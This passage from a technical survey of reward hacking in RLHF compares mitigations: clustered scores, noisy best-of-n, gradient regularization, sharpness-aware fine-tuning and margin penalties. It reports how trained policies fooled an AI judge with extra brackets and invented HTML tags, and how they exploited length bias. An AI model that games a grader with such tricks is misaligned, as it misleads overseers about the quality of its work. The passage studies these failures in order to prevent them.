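| GRM | 39.5 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 45.1 |

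The largest gains came from limiting the harm done by training. With GRM at the lighter KL penalty and ArmoRM at both penalties, the policy trained on clustered scores did much better than the one trained on raw scores, but still worse than with no training. For GRM, moving to the heavier penalty helped more than clustering. The fall from 51.6 to 33.4 for Skywork V2 doesn't count as significant because it comes from one failed run out of three, in which the policy answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question. Viswanathan and colleagues note that the same failure occurred with raw scores.

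All of these results come from one base model and one algorithm, GRPO. Clustering may help GRPO more than it would help other algorithms, because GRPO magnifies small differences between equally good answers but learns nothing from a group in which every answer ties. Clustering made training take about 15% longer. It could also lower a policy's peak by slowing its learning, since ties remove useful differences along with spurious ones.

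### Adding noise to the selection

Unlike rescaling, adding random noise to the scores can change which answer best-of-n selects. In *Privacy Without Regret*, Jain, Bhattad and Ray Chowdhury (2026) add noise to protect the people whose preferences trained the reward model, since the selected answers can leak information about individual comparisons. They add a separate random number to each answer's score and pick the answer with the highest total. The random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail.

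With noise of scale s, this selects answer i with probability

exp(r_i/s)/Σ exp(r_j/s)

As n grows, the distribution of selected answers approaches π0(y)·exp(r(y)/s)/Z, which is the optimal policy under a KL penalty with β = s. Noisy best-of-n therefore applies a KL penalty without training a policy.

Jain and colleagues define the hacking gap as the average error of the selected answer, meaning how much the reward model overrates it. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ_r under the starting policy, the gap for plain best-of-n can grow as σ_r√(log n), without limit. With noise it converges to

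σ_r²/s

because multiplying a normal density by exp(error/s) shifts its mean by exactly that amount. With σ_r and s both equal to 1, the noisy gap levels off at 1. The largest of 1,000 errors averages 3.2, which is the most that plain best-of-1,000 could incur.

The limit depends on the assumptions. For general errors with the same average size, the bound can grow exponentially as the noise shrinks. With heavy-tailed errors, the average that defines Z may be infinite, so there is no such limit. The formula also requires a very large number of answers, at least about 10,000 when true rewards are between 0 and 5 and s = 1.

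Noise can shrink the hacking gap without improving the answer. If quality is also normal and independent of the error, the noise limits the gain in quality to Var(quality)/s. It reduces the gains in quality and error by the same proportion, as a smaller n would. Noise can improve on plain best-of-n only where strong selection makes answers worse.

That did happen with some reward models. Jain and colleagues applied both methods to 4,096 answers per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft language model. These are the percentage changes in accuracy compared with a single random answer:

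| Reward model | School mathematics, plain | School mathematics, noisy | MATH, plain | MATH, noisy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oasst (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.2 | 0.3 | −5.2 | 1.3 |
| Gemma (2 billion) | −1.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Llama (3 billion) | 7.6 | 6.9 | 10.8 | 9.1 |
| Armo (7 billion) | 6.5 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 4.5 |

Noise removed the harm done by the weakest reward model but did not make that model useful, and it lowered results with the stronger ones by between 0.7 and 1.7 points. On a third set of questions, in mathematics and chemistry, noise turned a 12.7% loss with the Llama reward model into a 1.9% gain.

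A second method by Jain and colleagues did better than noisy best-of-n in every combination they report for Phi-3-Mini. It accepts an answer with a probability that rises linearly above a threshold, rather than exponentially, so extreme scores count for much less. An answer 10 points above the threshold is twice as likely to be accepted as one 5 points above it, whereas exponential weighting with s = 1 would make it 148 times as likely.

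The right amount of noise depends on how large the reward model's errors are and how often the starting policy produces good answers, and a developer usually knows neither. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) estimate the best settings from a small set of prompts whose answers have gold scores. They put one weight on the reward model's score and another on the log probability of the answer under the starting policy, then adjust both to maximize the average gold score of the selected answers. The first weight works like 1/s, so on its own it mostly controls the strength of optimization. It can be negative if the reward model tends to prefer wrong answers. The second weight can change which answer ranks first, because it favors answers that are likely under the starting policy.

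## Whether sharp or confident scores mark exploitable places

Capping, clustering and random noise apply the same rule to every answer. A developer who knew which high scores were false could discount only those. Some researchers think an exploit sits on a narrow spike, where similar answers score much lower, while a good answer sits on a broad rise, where similar answers also score well. Others look for scores that are too confident.

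### Steep scores and wide margins

A reward is sharp in the answer if a small change to the answer changes the score a lot, as when two paraphrases of the same summary score 1 and 4. It is sharp in the policy's parameters if a small change to those parameters lowers the policy's average score a lot. A large margin, meaning a large gap between two answers' scores, need not involve either kind of sharpness. A careful explanation and an insult may also score 4 and 1, but they are so different that we would expect their scores to differ.

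A policy's reward can be flat with respect to its parameters even when it is sharp with respect to its outputs. For example, a policy that always gives the same exploit may still give it after a small parameter change, so its reward stays the same even if every paraphrase of the exploit scores badly.

Dividing every score by ten makes margins and both kinds of sharpness ten times smaller without changing the ranking. So low sharpness can't show that one reward model is safer than another unless their scores share a scale. At most, it can show which answers to trust under a single reward model.

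### Why a steep score may be a wrong score

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) connect sharpness to error by assuming that true quality changes gradually, so nearly identical answers have nearly equal quality. If the reward model gives two such answers very different scores, we can tell without a gold label that at least one score is wrong.

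Let L be the fastest rate at which true reward can change with distance. Call two answers close if they lie within a distance δ, and let P be the share of the policy's answer pairs that are close but differ by more than K in proxy score. Then

excess loss ≥ 2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))²·P

where the excess loss is the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's own answers, minus the loss that the true reward would have. To see why, note that the true margin of a close pair is at most Lδ, so neither answer's true chance of winning exceeds σ(Lδ). The reward model gives one of them a chance above σ(K). Stating the wrong probability for a yes-or-no event costs at least twice the squared error in the probability, and that happens on a share P of the pairs.

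Suppose that 5% of pairs are close but have scores that differ by more than 3 points, while their true rewards differ by at most 0.2. Then σ(3) is 0.953 and σ(0.2) is 0.550, so the excess loss is at least 2 × 0.403² × 0.05, or 0.016. (This bound is loose, since computing the excess loss directly gives at least 0.036.) Random guessing has a loss of 0.69, so even this many sharp pairs raise the loss only slightly. If one pair in a thousand is sharp, the bound drops to 0.0003, although a single spike can be enough to make best-of-n choose a bad response.

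Ackermann and colleagues then connect P to something that a developer can control during training:

1. A penalty on the gradient of the average proxy reward steers training towards maxima that are flat in the policy's parameters.
2. Around such a maximum, a small change in the parameters shifts the policy's typical answer a little and hardly lowers the average reward. The reward is therefore also fairly flat around that typical answer.
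3. If the slope of the reward can't change abruptly, steep pairs can occur only some way from the typical answer, where the policy seldom goes. So P is small.

The last step has a formula too. Suppose answers are points on a line and the policy's answers have a standard deviation of 1. If h is the largest drop in average reward when their mean moves by up to D, and c is the fastest rate at which the reward's slope can change, then the slope at the mean is at most h/D + cD/2 + 0.8c, where 0.8 is the average distance of an answer from the mean.

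With h = 0.1, D = 1 and c = 0.3, that comes to 0.49. A sharp pair, whose scores differ by more than 1 point per unit of distance, needs a slope above 1 somewhere, and the slope can't exceed 1 within (1 − 0.49)/0.3 = 1.7 of the mean. About 9% of answers fall outside that range, so at most 18% of pairs can be sharp. If h is 0.4, the limit rises to 97%, which is almost no restriction.

The proof covers continuous actions, such as the force a robot applies, with bell-shaped noise added. Text, however, is discrete and has no obvious measure of distance. Ackermann and colleagues suggest using the distance between a language model's internal representations, which should reflect meaning. They concede that quality may not change gradually in reasoning tasks, where arguably only one exact answer deserves any reward.

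The bound shows that sharp pairs imply errors, but a reward model without sharp pairs can still be wrong. If it gives every answer the same score, P is zero and the loss is 0.69. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favor maxima that are flat and wrong, and could even cause reward hacking in that case, though they know of no reward with such maxima. A bias towards length may be an example. Each extra sentence adds a little to the score, so similar answers get similar scores, yet policies in several experiments exploited the bias.

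### Penalizing the gradient

The method, gradient regularization, trains the policy to maximize

average proxy reward − γ·(length of the gradient)²

The gradient measures how the average reward changes with each of the policy's parameters, and γ sets the penalty's strength. To estimate the penalty's effect, Ackermann and colleagues compute the gradient, move the parameters a tiny step along it and compute it again. In one set of runs, this lengthened a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

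At the top of any peak, sharp or flat, the gradient is zero. So the penalty doesn't lower the peaks themselves but makes it costly to cross steep ground on the way to them. Take again the prompt with a mediocre answer A, a good answer B and an exploit C, which have proxy scores of 0, 1 and 2. For a policy with one adjustable number per answer, stronger optimization (a smaller KL penalty β) changes the gradient like this:

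| β | Share of C | Gold reward | Length of gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting policy | 1.0% | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 4.3% | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 13.6% | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 57.7% | −0.16 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | −1.00 | 0.003 |

The gradient shrinks as the policy settles on the good answer, grows as it moves to the exploit, and almost vanishes once the exploit has taken over. A growing gradient can be a sign that reward hacking is in progress, and a heavy enough penalty might keep the policy on the good answer. But a small gradient doesn't show that the policy is safe, because the gradient is smallest when the policy always exploits.

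Ackermann and colleagues first tested the idea indirectly, by resetting the KL penalty's reference policy to the current policy every few hundred steps. In theory, these resets only weaken the penalty, because the optimal policy after k rounds is π0·exp(k·r/β)/Z, the same as for a single run with a penalty of β/k.

In practice, resets did more. On Reddit summaries, with a gold model as judge, a policy with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% without. Its gold score at a given KL divergence was also higher than with any fixed penalty tested. Two of the other three policies also improved, and the third stayed about the same.

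Within each round, the gradient rose sharply and then shrank. Sharpness in the policy's parameters and the reward model's loss on the policy's current answers fell with it. Because this pattern repeated in each round, a slow drift over the whole run can't explain it. But the policy moves fastest early in each round, and that alone might raise all three measures.

They then compared explicit gradient regularization with a KL penalty on general instructions. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred to a reference answer, for three sizes of Qwen2.5:

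| Regularization | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting policy | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| None | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

Gradient regularization performed best at every size. When Ackermann and colleagues repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment twice with new starting policies and reward models, gradient regularization beat the KL penalty by 3.2 and 1.7 points. But resets did slightly better than gradient regularization with the most accurate of the three reward models.

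GPT-4.1 Nano also supplied the training labels, so the test can't detect exploits of that model's biases. The researchers stopped each run early based on its win rate in training, so the table compares the runs at their peaks and doesn't show how far quality falls afterwards.

A test on school mathematics comes closer to showing that. The reward came either from an answer key or from a small AI judge that could see the correct answer, with some extra reward for correct formatting in both cases. These are the percentages of test problems solved:

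| Reward | Policy | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer key | 0.5 billion | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Answer key | 1.5 billion | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| AI judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| AI judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

Without regularization, the policies learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the gradient grew as true accuracy began to fall. Gradient regularization prevented most of the damage. It also helped by 3 to 4 points when the answer key, which gives wrong answers no credit, replaced the judge, so part of its benefit is probably better training in general. Ackermann and colleagues think it also keeps the policy from concentrating on the easy formatting reward. The comparison with the KL penalty is less reliable here because they reused conservative settings from the earlier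 experiments instead of tuning the penalty for this task.

The most direct support for their theory comes from a smaller run on summaries. Strong gradient regularization lowered the reward model's loss on the policy's answers below its value at the start of training, which neither resets nor an ordinary KL penalty did. The policy seems to have moved to answers that the reward model scores more accurately than the initial ones, which is more than staying close to the starting policy would achieve.

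### Sharp rewards for image generators

Distance is easier to define for images than for text. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, studied training methods that pass the reward model's gradient back through the image and into the generator. This tells the generator how to change each pixel to raise the score, including changes too faint for people to notice. They define sharpness in the answer as the average of

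r(x) − (lowest score of any image within a distance ρ of x)

and approximate the lowest score by taking one step of length ρ straight down the gradient.

One study fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 against the reward model HPSv2 and tracked the reward's sharpness and the image quality during training. Sharper rewards correlated with lower quality. The correlation was −0.80 when PickScore, another reward model, measured quality, and −0.67 when ImageReward, a third, did.

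These correlations are weak evidence that sharpness causes or even marks the errors. If sharpness rises steadily through a run while quality falls steadily, the two will correlate at nearly −1 whatever the reason. Comparing images from the same checkpoint would remove the effect of training time. Kim and Sim also chose the single-step version because it correlated best with quality, which makes the result look slightly stronger than it is. PickScore and ImageReward, like HPSv2, learned from human preferences, so an exploit that works on all three would be mistaken for an improvement.

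Changing the sharpness is a better test than watching it. Kim and Sim trained generators on the lowest score nearby instead of the score itself, looking for the lowest score under small changes to both the image and the generator's parameters. A narrow spike then earns nothing, because its neighbors score badly. These are the results for four existing training methods on DrawBench, a set of test prompts, without and then with flattening:

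| Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 24.02 | 21.02 | −0.147 |
| DRaFT-LV | 25.59, 26.67 | 20.96, 21.12 | −0.062, 0.035 |
| AlignProp | 25.12, 29.59 | 20.98, 21.51 | −0.033, 0.268 |
| ReFL | 31.08, 31.67 | 21.57, 21.70 | 0.536, 0.671 |
| DRTune | 30.63, 31.16 | 21.34, 21.52 | 0.477, 0.540 |

Ordinary training with DRaFT-LV and AlignProp raised the HPSv2.1 score but pushed PickScore slightly below its level before training, a mild case of reward hacking. Flattening brought PickScore back above that level.

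But with every method, flattening also raised HPSv2.1, the kind of score the generators trained on. If flattening only removed exploits, that score should have fallen or stayed level while the others rose. The generators seem to have optimized better overall, and the table doesn't distinguish this from greater resistance to exploitation. Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare images, but they consider the study too small for firm conclusions.

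Reinforcement learning on text gives the policy less to exploit because it uses only the reward model's scores for answers the policy has written, not the reward model's gradient. A spike in the score therefore can't affect training unless a sampled answer hits it.

### Paraphrases and single mistakes

For text, the closest equivalent of a faint change to an image is a change of wording that keeps the meaning. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered the prompts and answers of a standard benchmark in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing, adding typos or putting spaces around punctuation. Leading reward models were very sharp in this sense. In one case, swapping the format in which the right and wrong solutions stated their final results cut accuracy on mathematics from over 95% to 73%.

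To flatten the scores, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on answers with numerical ratings s, using the loss

(r(answer) − s)² + α·(r(answer) − r(paraphrase))²

with α = 10. The table gives accuracy in percent on the original benchmark and on the altered version:

| Questions | Ordinary, original | Ordinary, altered | Flattened, original | Flattened, altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
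| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

Flattening lowered performance on the original questions by 2 to 6 points. It raised performance on the altered ones by 3 or 4 points, except in safety, which the training data did not cover. It also protected against alterations quite unlike paraphrasing. Adding the same paraphrases to the training data without training the model to give them similar scores helped less, so the gain doesn't come only from extra data.

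An AI judge also preferred the flattened model's results to the ordinary model's, in up to 59% of comparisons, both in best-of-64 and after training on the selected answers. The flattened model did better at the same n even though it was less accurate on the usual benchmark. But choosing among 64 answers is moderate optimization, and the benchmark has formatting quirks that let a model score well for the wrong reasons.

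Small changes do sometimes alter quality completely. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, give the example of two programs that are almost identical except that one contains a logical error. A reward model ought to be steep there, and they show why ordinary training makes it too flat. At the final scoring layer, the size of the update from one pair is

(1 − σ(margin))·(distance between the two answers' representations)

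The first factor is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly, as it should be. The second depends only on how differently the network represents the two answers. Two pairs that the model ranks equally wrongly can therefore have very different effects, and the effect is weaker for a pair whose answers differ by a single mistake.

The proposed remedy, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by this distance, relative to a running average. This pushes the model to separate similar answers more strongly, which is roughly the opposite of flattening. With Gemma 2B, accuracy on reasoning questions rose from 75.4% to 80.7%, and the average over all categories rose from 72.3% to 73.6%. Label smoothing, which weakens every update, lowered reasoning accuracy to 72.3%. In best-of-n sampling with up to 402 answers, a gold model consistently gave higher scores to the answers NormBT chose than to those chosen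 using the ordinary loss, label smoothing or two other variants.

The two results are compatible because a reward model should be flat where only the wording changes and steep where a small edit turns a right answer into a wrong one. A measure of overall sharpness combines sensitivity to both kinds of change. The clustered scores that helped Viswanathan and colleagues also complicate the idea that steepness marks errors, because they jump by a whole rank at every cluster boundary.

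### Large margins

On ordinary data, a reward model's confidence is mostly a good sign, as Wang and colleagues found when they checked human labels against GPT-4's. But Fu and colleagues found that the highest scores are a much poorer guide to quality on the answers of trained policies. A policy whose answers win by wide margins may also look suspicious because such margins imply more agreement than human judges usually reach.

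Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, look for the source of overconfidence inside the network. The score is a dot product of a weight vector w and the answer's representation h, so

r = (length of w)·(length of h)·cos(angle between them)

The length of w hardly changes in training, and in Hong and colleagues' runs it stayed within about 2% of 1. So to widen a margin, the network has to move the representations of the two answers apart or turn their difference towards w. Hong and colleagues saw the distance between the representations grow throughout training, and a few pairs ended up very far apart. They argue that the resulting spread in the lengths of representations is the main cause of overoptimization, by which they mean accuracy rising on familiar data but stalling or falling elsewhere.

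They tested this with several changes to the loss. A version that widens margins further was consistently less accurate than the ordinary loss, which fits their account. A version that stops widening the margin once it reaches a fixed size was sometimes better on answers from unfamiliar language models. But dividing the margin by the size of the scores, which most directly removes the incentive for confident scores, did worse than the ordinary loss in every test.

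Their own method did best. It adds

λ·(average of all scores in the batch)²

to the loss. As a limit on confidence, this is odd. A pair with scores of 5 and −5 adds nothing to the penalty, and neither does a pair with scores of 50 and −50. What the penalty discourages is a batch in which the scores are high or low overall, much like the term that Eisenstein and colleagues used to keep scores centered. (The gradient printed in the paper grows with each answer's own score, which would fit a penalty on the average squared score instead.) The method did reduce the spread of representation lengths, but its success says little about whether wide margins do harm.

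It also had a measurable cost. These are accuracies in percent on RM-Bench for 8-billion-parameter reward models. The benchmark's hard pairs differ only subtly:

| λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

The strongest penalty raised accuracy by 8 points on hard pairs and lowered it by 6.5 on easy ones. Overall accuracy stayed the same, so a developer who looked only at that figure would see no difference between these models. The trade may be a good one, since Hong and colleagues cite earlier findings that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts the quality of the resulting policy, while accuracy on easy pairs hardly predicts it at all.

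In reinforcement learning with a gold model, reward levelled off in the second half of training with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the penalized one. The comparison is by training step, so slower optimization could explain some of the difference. With the 8-billion-parameter models, the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval, an automatic test that corrects for length, was 9.0% with the penalized reward model and 8.4% with the ordinary one. The penalized model's policy also gave answers that were 39% shorter, which is the more striking result because padding is a common exploit. When Xie and colleagues tried the penalty on Gemma 2B, average accuracy didn't change and accuracy on reasoning fell by a point.

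### What image classifiers showed earlier

Researchers studying image classifiers had much of this dispute before reward models became common. They wanted to stop attackers from altering a classifier's output with tiny changes to an image.

Randomized smoothing is a defense that works on a classifier that is already trained. As Kim and Sim describe it, the defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all and takes the most common result. This guarantees that no sufficiently small change to the image can alter the result, but not that the result is right. The equivalent for text would be to average an answer's score with those of its paraphrases. An exploit that scores 5 while nine paraphrases score 0 would drop to 0.5, but one whose paraphrases all score 5 would still score 5.

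Defensive distillation, which trains networks on softened labels, appeared to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner designed stronger attacks that succeeded every time (*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, 2017). The defense had shrunk the gradients that earlier attacks relied on but left the network's errors in place. Best-of-n doesn't use gradients, so shrinking them would not protect a reward model against it.

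Memorized label noise is the closest parallel to the case for underfitting. A network that memorizes a wrong label for a training image has to give the wrong output in some small region around that image. Few test images fall inside such regions, so ordinary accuracy barely drops, but many are close enough for an attacker to push them in. In experiments on handwritten digits, *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) found that errors under attack rose sharply as label noise increased, while ordinary test errors grew much more slowly. Stopping training early reduced the vulnerability. We would expect the same for reward models, based on the three-option example from Zhu and colleagues.

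*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves that memorizing label noise guarantees this kind of vulnerability, given enough data. But it finds that naturally occurring label errors do less harm than labels flipped at random. Many experiments on reward models flip a random quarter of the labels, so they may exaggerate how much a developer gains by preventing memorization.

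Weak but useful features can also make a model exploitable. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes data with one reliable feature, which matches the true label 95% of the time, and many weak ones. A classifier can reach 99% accuracy by combining the weak features, but an attacker can shift each of them slightly and reverse the combined prediction. Any classifier that is 99% accurate on this data gets at most 19% right under attack. Length, tone and formatting resemble these weak features. They help predict which answer people prefer, so an accurate reward model will use them, and a policy can easily change them.

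A looser fit doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) studies linear models that fit noisy data exactly and still predict well on new data. It proves that such models are always vulnerable to attack, even when the true relationship is not. The usual way to loosen a linear model's fit is ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. Under certain conditions, no penalty strength keeps both the ordinary error and the error under attack small.

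*Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) proves that linear classifiers trained on attacked examples can come close to the lowest possible error, both with and without an attacker, even though they fit the noisy labels. The result holds when the attacks are moderate. In that setting, fitting the data closely does no harm if the training also covers the attacks.

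These theorems concern an attacker who starts from a particular image and may change it only slightly, whereas a policy can move to any answer its starting model might produce, however far that is from the good ones. Flattening the reward around ordinary answers protects against odd punctuation and stray HTML tags, but a policy that turns half its answers into lists has moved outside the flattened region.
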